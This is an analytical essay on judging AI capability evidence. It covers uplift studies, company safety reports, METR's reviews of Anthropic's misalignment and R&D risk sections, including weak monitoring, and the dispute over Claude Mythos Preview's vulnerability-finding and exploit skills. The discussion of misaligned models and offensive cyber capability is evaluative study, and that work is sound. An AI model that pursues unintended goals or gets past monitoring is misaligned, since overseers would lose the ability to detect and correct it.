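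Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had problems such as small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. They recommend that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They also recommend testing the model alone as a third condition. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers.

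Vaccaro and colleagues mainly measure the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and they give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect worth worrying about. This can be a bad threshold when unaided people already do fairly well. If they score 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, even if the model brings everyone to 100%. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. They treat this as a warning that the model may have given people a wholly new ability. But if 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 25 would contain no successes 28% of the time. Reporting both success rates, with their uncertainty, would avoid these problems.

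Because trials with people take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to predict uplift for new models, with human trials as spot checks. The predictions would depend on how well safe tasks represent dangerous ones, and researchers can't check that directly without running the experiments they are trying to avoid.

### What companies reported in 2025

Stein-Perlman accused the leading companies of publishing test results without explaining why the results implied safety, in reports on models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices in a dangerous way, but did not explain why such good results meant they had not yet reached that point. Google reported six multiple-choice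 tests without comparing the scores with people's.

In its report, Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones affected its decision. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd, including the one for Anthropic's uplift experiment. Anthropic also repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This didn't show Sonnet was safe, because both models could have been above the threshold.

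The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges to be worrying, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say what score would have worried it. For one group of tests, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had already passed two out of three. Stein-Perlman thought Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google hadn't said what would change its mind either.

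A company might reply that explaining its reasoning in detail would help people misuse its models. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers of a weapons test, but a much weaker reason to withhold the score that would have changed the company's decision, which it can usually state without revealing how to do anything dangerous. Because of these omissions, an outsider couldn't have used the reports to check the companies' conclusion that their models weren't dangerous, though the omissions don't show that the conclusion was wrong.

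Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic added safeguards when its tests could no longer rule out the danger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic was letting METR review its arguments about risk. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, which depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

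The August report covered a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from this to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

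METR had other reasons to think the risk was low, so it didn't need to find Anthropic's argument convincing. Whether a best guess is good enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. A reviewer who thought a model was 95% likely to be safe would be right to call it probably safe, but a regulator who accepts at most a 1% chance of danger would still need to act.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback didn't change their conclusions. The internal version made a difference in one respect, because its examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

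The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. *Safety Cases* predicted in 2024 that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities too, so its developer would have to base the safety argument on safeguards or the model's behavior instead.

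After Anthropic gave it much more access, METR published another review in November, this time of the August report's section on automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

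Anthropic's public and private accounts of the evidence differed in confidence. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a speedup above that factor was plausible, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

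An early-warning threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare, so reacting too early should usually do less harm than reacting too late. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. By that standard, a plausible crossing in 2026 should have justified precautions, even if the best estimate was just below the threshold of 2.

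## Why do developers and critics read the same results differently?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Some security experts agreed, while others called the announcement a marketing stunt. The two sides argued for months, often citing the same results.

### The evidence for a leap

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a way of using it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described its model as "a leap in these cyber skills", meaning both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It let about 50 organizations that make or maintain important software use the model, and provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model.

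*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody had known about these flaws, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Anthropic also compared models on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced one 181 times.

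Outsiders could inspect very few of the vulnerabilities, because more than 99% were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, short codes computed from the hidden documents. A company can use a hash to prove later that it hasn't altered a document, but not that the document is correct. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

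The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called Anthropic's results a "highlight reel" because the company hadn't said how often the model flagged code that was fine. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, also objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and that the restricted release kept experts from checking the claims.

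Anthropic supplied some of the missing figures in its *Project Glasswing* update of May 22. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, which eases the worry about false alarms, at least for this group. But the reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical, so the earlier figure of 89% had made the severity ratings look more reliable than they were.

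One outside tester, the AI Security Institute, did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

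### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

The most quoted skeptic was Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", though he added that the model might do better on other software.

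Defenders of the model replied that curl is so thoroughly tested that little was left to find. This can't be the whole explanation. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reported later that month that the project already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, only one of which Mythos had found. However, the others came from many people searching over several weeks, while Mythos had made a single scan.

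In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same work. He gave eight small models the faulty section of code behind one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries, and all eight found the flaw. Only one fully worked out the harder OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledged that picking out the right section for the models made the task easier. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, larger models found neither flaw when the company Semgrep asked them to search the whole files.

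A reader then suggested giving the small models the repaired code. Fort tested six of them, running each three times, and three of the models reported a flaw in every run. Those three had also reported a flaw every time in the faulty code, so their reports were no evidence that the code was faulty. Fort added this result to his article and argued that a good system around the model could catch such false reports.

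Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

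The evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic's partners were spending far more to look for them. If a company finds ten times as many flaws after searching ten times as hard, its new tool may be no better than the old one. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It found that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

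Later evidence cast more doubt on that judgment of severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public list of vulnerabilities about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also noted that only 202 of 26,153 findings were listed as fixed, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245. The small number of fixes is weak evidence against the model, because people have to check, report and repair each flaw. The withdrawals are more worrying, but withdrawing a false report may take less time than fixing a real flaw, so the early figures could exaggerate the share of findings that were false.

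### One word, several claims

Much of the argument was about what "leap" meant.

| What "leap" might mean | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploits flaws much more often than earlier models | Strong |
| Finds many more flaws for the same money | Unclear |
| Can find serious flaws, which earlier models couldn't | False |
| Can break into well-defended systems | Not tested by the AI Security Institute |

The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected that Mythos's capability wasn't new, since Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 found over 500 serious flaws. He was right that Opus 4.6 could find flaws, but it had hardly ever managed to exploit them in the Firefox experiment. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, separated the question of whether Mythos was surprising from whether it was dangerous. He thought that Mythos was roughly on trend for its size and date, but that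 the trend had now crossed a threshold where hacking ability was frightening.

### Priors, costs and access

People also brought different expectations to the announcement. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, then released it nine months later without any obvious disaster. Someone who remembered this would have doubted another company's claim that its model was too dangerous to release, while someone who had just watched Opus 4.6 find hundreds of flaws would have found the claim more believable.

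They could also disagree about how strong the evidence was. If Anthropic would have published a list of spectacular discoveries whether or not the model was a leap in capability, the list should hardly change anyone's mind. A reader who trusted the company to mention disappointing results would learn more from the list. The outside tests were more useful because readers could rely on them with less trust in the company.

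Even people who agreed on the probability could recommend different actions. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to defer any decision that relied on Anthropic's claim until independent experts could review a promised report in July. Acting urgently makes sense for cheap precautions, such as installing security updates faster, and waiting makes sense for expensive purchases. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, suspected the claims were overhyped but still wanted governments to regulate such releases, because outsiders couldn't tell real concern from marketing.

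Unequal access to the model made these disagreements harder to resolve. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos Preview, waited for weeks, and then accepted an offer from someone else to run the scan and send him a report, so he couldn't try other prompts. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold unpatched flaws, but it could have let more outside experts test the model under confidentiality agreements. In October 2026 it expanded a program that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models.

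### Interest on both sides

Anthropic sells AI models, so it gains if customers believe its latest one is the best at security. Some of its critics had something to sell too. Fort's company, AISLE, makes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and his main conclusion was that the system around a model matters more than the model. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. Schneier used AISLE's research as evidence when he called Mythos hype, and he appears to be an adviser to the company, according to a footnote in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that cites LinkedIn.

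None of these interests makes a result false. Anyone can rerun Fort's tests because he published the transcripts, and he included results that weakened his case. These interests matter more when readers can't check how someone chose the examples or ran the tests.

Organizations that evaluate AI can have conflicts of interest too. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored around 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement earlier and that OpenAI had agreed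 verbally not to train on the problems. It also said that it should have been more open.

The funding didn't show that OpenAI had cheated, but it made contamination a more plausible explanation for the score. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The model version, computing budget and set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test, so the lower score didn't prove cheating either. The best remedy was a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, which Epoch AI was preparing when the dispute began. If Epoch AI had disclosed the funding at the start, readers could have asked for that set before they saw the score.

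### Moving goalposts

Developers often complain that critics set a test, watch a machine pass it, and then decide that the test never mattered. Researchers call this the AI effect. A well-known version, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Gilestro says skeptics treated New Caledonian crows similarly, finding a new reason to cite instinct or conditioning each time researchers showed that the crows could do something clever with tools. He concludes that attributing intelligence is "not governed by evidence alone", because people judge the same behavior differently depending on who or what produced it.

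But a passed test sometimes shows that the test was poor. Before computers played chess well, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but it couldn't do anything else. The right response was to stop treating chess as a test of broad intelligence. Gilestro agrees that a single change like this can be "reasonable updating" and objects only to a pattern of such changes.

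The change is reasonable in the chess case because there was evidence against Deep Blue's broad intelligence besides the fact that it was a machine. It plainly could not hold a conversation. Likewise, BERT's good score on a test of logical inference stopped being impressive once researchers found sentence pairs that BERT got wrong. A critic who rejects a test after a model passes it should be able to point to a failure of this kind. Gilestro also wants critics to name their next test in advance.

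Developers can also change which claim is being argued over. In April Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In May, after critics had argued that other models could also find flaws, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits was "what concerned us most". Although this looks like a retreat to the claim that was easier to defend, the narrower claim wasn't an afterthought, since Anthropic had already published the Firefox results in April.

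### Arguments about understanding and general intelligence

On March 25, 2025, Emily Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand or only mimic their training data. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that chatbots understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and that people can judge it only by interacting with and probing a system.

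Neither side thought a benchmark could settle whether language models understand. Bender argued that a test samples only a small part of the world, and that a model's output mostly shows how closely it has modeled its training data. On her account of meaning, a model trained only on text lacks understanding, however well it answers. On the opposing view, understanding is in the eye of the beholder, so anyone impressed by a model has already found understanding in it. Better test results would give neither side a reason to concede.

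Bender's demand for open data is reasonable for claims that depend on what was in a model's training data. It matters less for proofs of open problems, where there was no existing answer to copy. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof without anyone having read all of it, so Bubeck was too cautious in predicting that people wouldn't accept mathematical breakthroughs by language models until humans could fully understand them.

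The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, which called some AI systems generally intelligent, had a similar problem of definition. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or expertise in every field, since no person has either. This is a good reply to critics who cite a single silly mistake, but a weaker one to those who think general intelligence should include learning a job and doing it unsupervised. Many people can do that, but the models in Epoch AI's November tests could not.

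Marcus wrote in April 2026 that Mythos probably wasn't artificial general intelligence, and found it telling that Anthropic's report said so little about the model's overall capabilities. Gilestro, who is much more sympathetic to claims of machine intelligence, accepts that a skeptic can reasonably ask whether doing well at many kinds of text counts as doing well in many environments. He thinks it does, because mathematics, fiction and planning are so different. The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree on this question, so listing what the models can and can't do would be more useful.

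### Who has been right about the pace of progress

Forecasts can show who was wrong because people can check them later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

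| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

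The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

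How accurate forecasters look depends partly on which people and questions someone chooses to score. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a different survey was 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, close to the actual score of 40.7%, but that the same forecasters underestimated a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that experts' predictions in a still older survey, covering 32 milestones, had been "just right" overall.

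The misses in Todd's list are also less independent than they look. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speedup in AI progress would last, and that many of his forecasts were halfway between the faster and slower trends. Because the speedup did last, one mistake made several forecasts too low. If it had faded, the cautious forecasters would have looked right on all those questions.

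Overconfidence is a separate problem from optimism or pessimism. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

### Bets with written criteria

A bet forces two people to agree on what counts as success. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes within three years. The bet covered five scenes, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. A system could produce ten images for each scene and had to get at least three scenes right.

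Alexander claimed victory that September, based on images from Google's Imagen. But the images showed robots instead of people, and Vitor and others objected that some details were wrong. Alexander withdrew his claim. In 2025 a newer image generator from OpenAI met the criteria, and Vitor conceded. Even with only five short descriptions to judge against, people could argue about whether a robot could stand in for a person. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still complains about prediction markets "gaming resolution criteria".

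Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a broader bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, writing Pulitzer-quality books, and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

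Disputes over this bet seem likely. One of the ten tasks is to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now do this for very long proofs, but the Lean code sometimes departs from the paper, as it did for Navier–Stokes, and the judges may have to decide whether that counts as converting the proof. The result could also mislead people, because Marcus will win even if AI can do seven of the ten tasks.

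People can settle vague predictions more easily when they are willing to admit mistakes. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that by 2025 AI might solve a specific word puzzle but would probably fail on "something nearby that's easy for humans". She could have kept looking for a nearby puzzle that AI failed, but according to *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated progress.

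### Being right and asking for enough evidence

These records give people who keep underestimating AI good reason to raise their estimates. They are weaker evidence about how much proof anyone should have demanded for a particular claim. Someone who doubted in 2025 that an existing model could solve a Millennium problem may have been right about that model, even if they would have been wrong about the models of 2026.

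A person who insists on strong evidence will be slower to accept real abilities but will also be fooled less often by false claims, such as DoNotPay's advertisements for a robot lawyer. Forecasting records mostly measure the first effect, because forecasters ask about benchmark scores and revenue and seldom ask whether a company's product works as advertised. A collection of failures like Raji and colleagues' covers false claims but not the real abilities that people were slow to accept. A fair comparison of standards would take all the capability claims made in some past year, apply each standard to the evidence available at the time, and count the true claims it would have rejected and the false ones it would have accepted.
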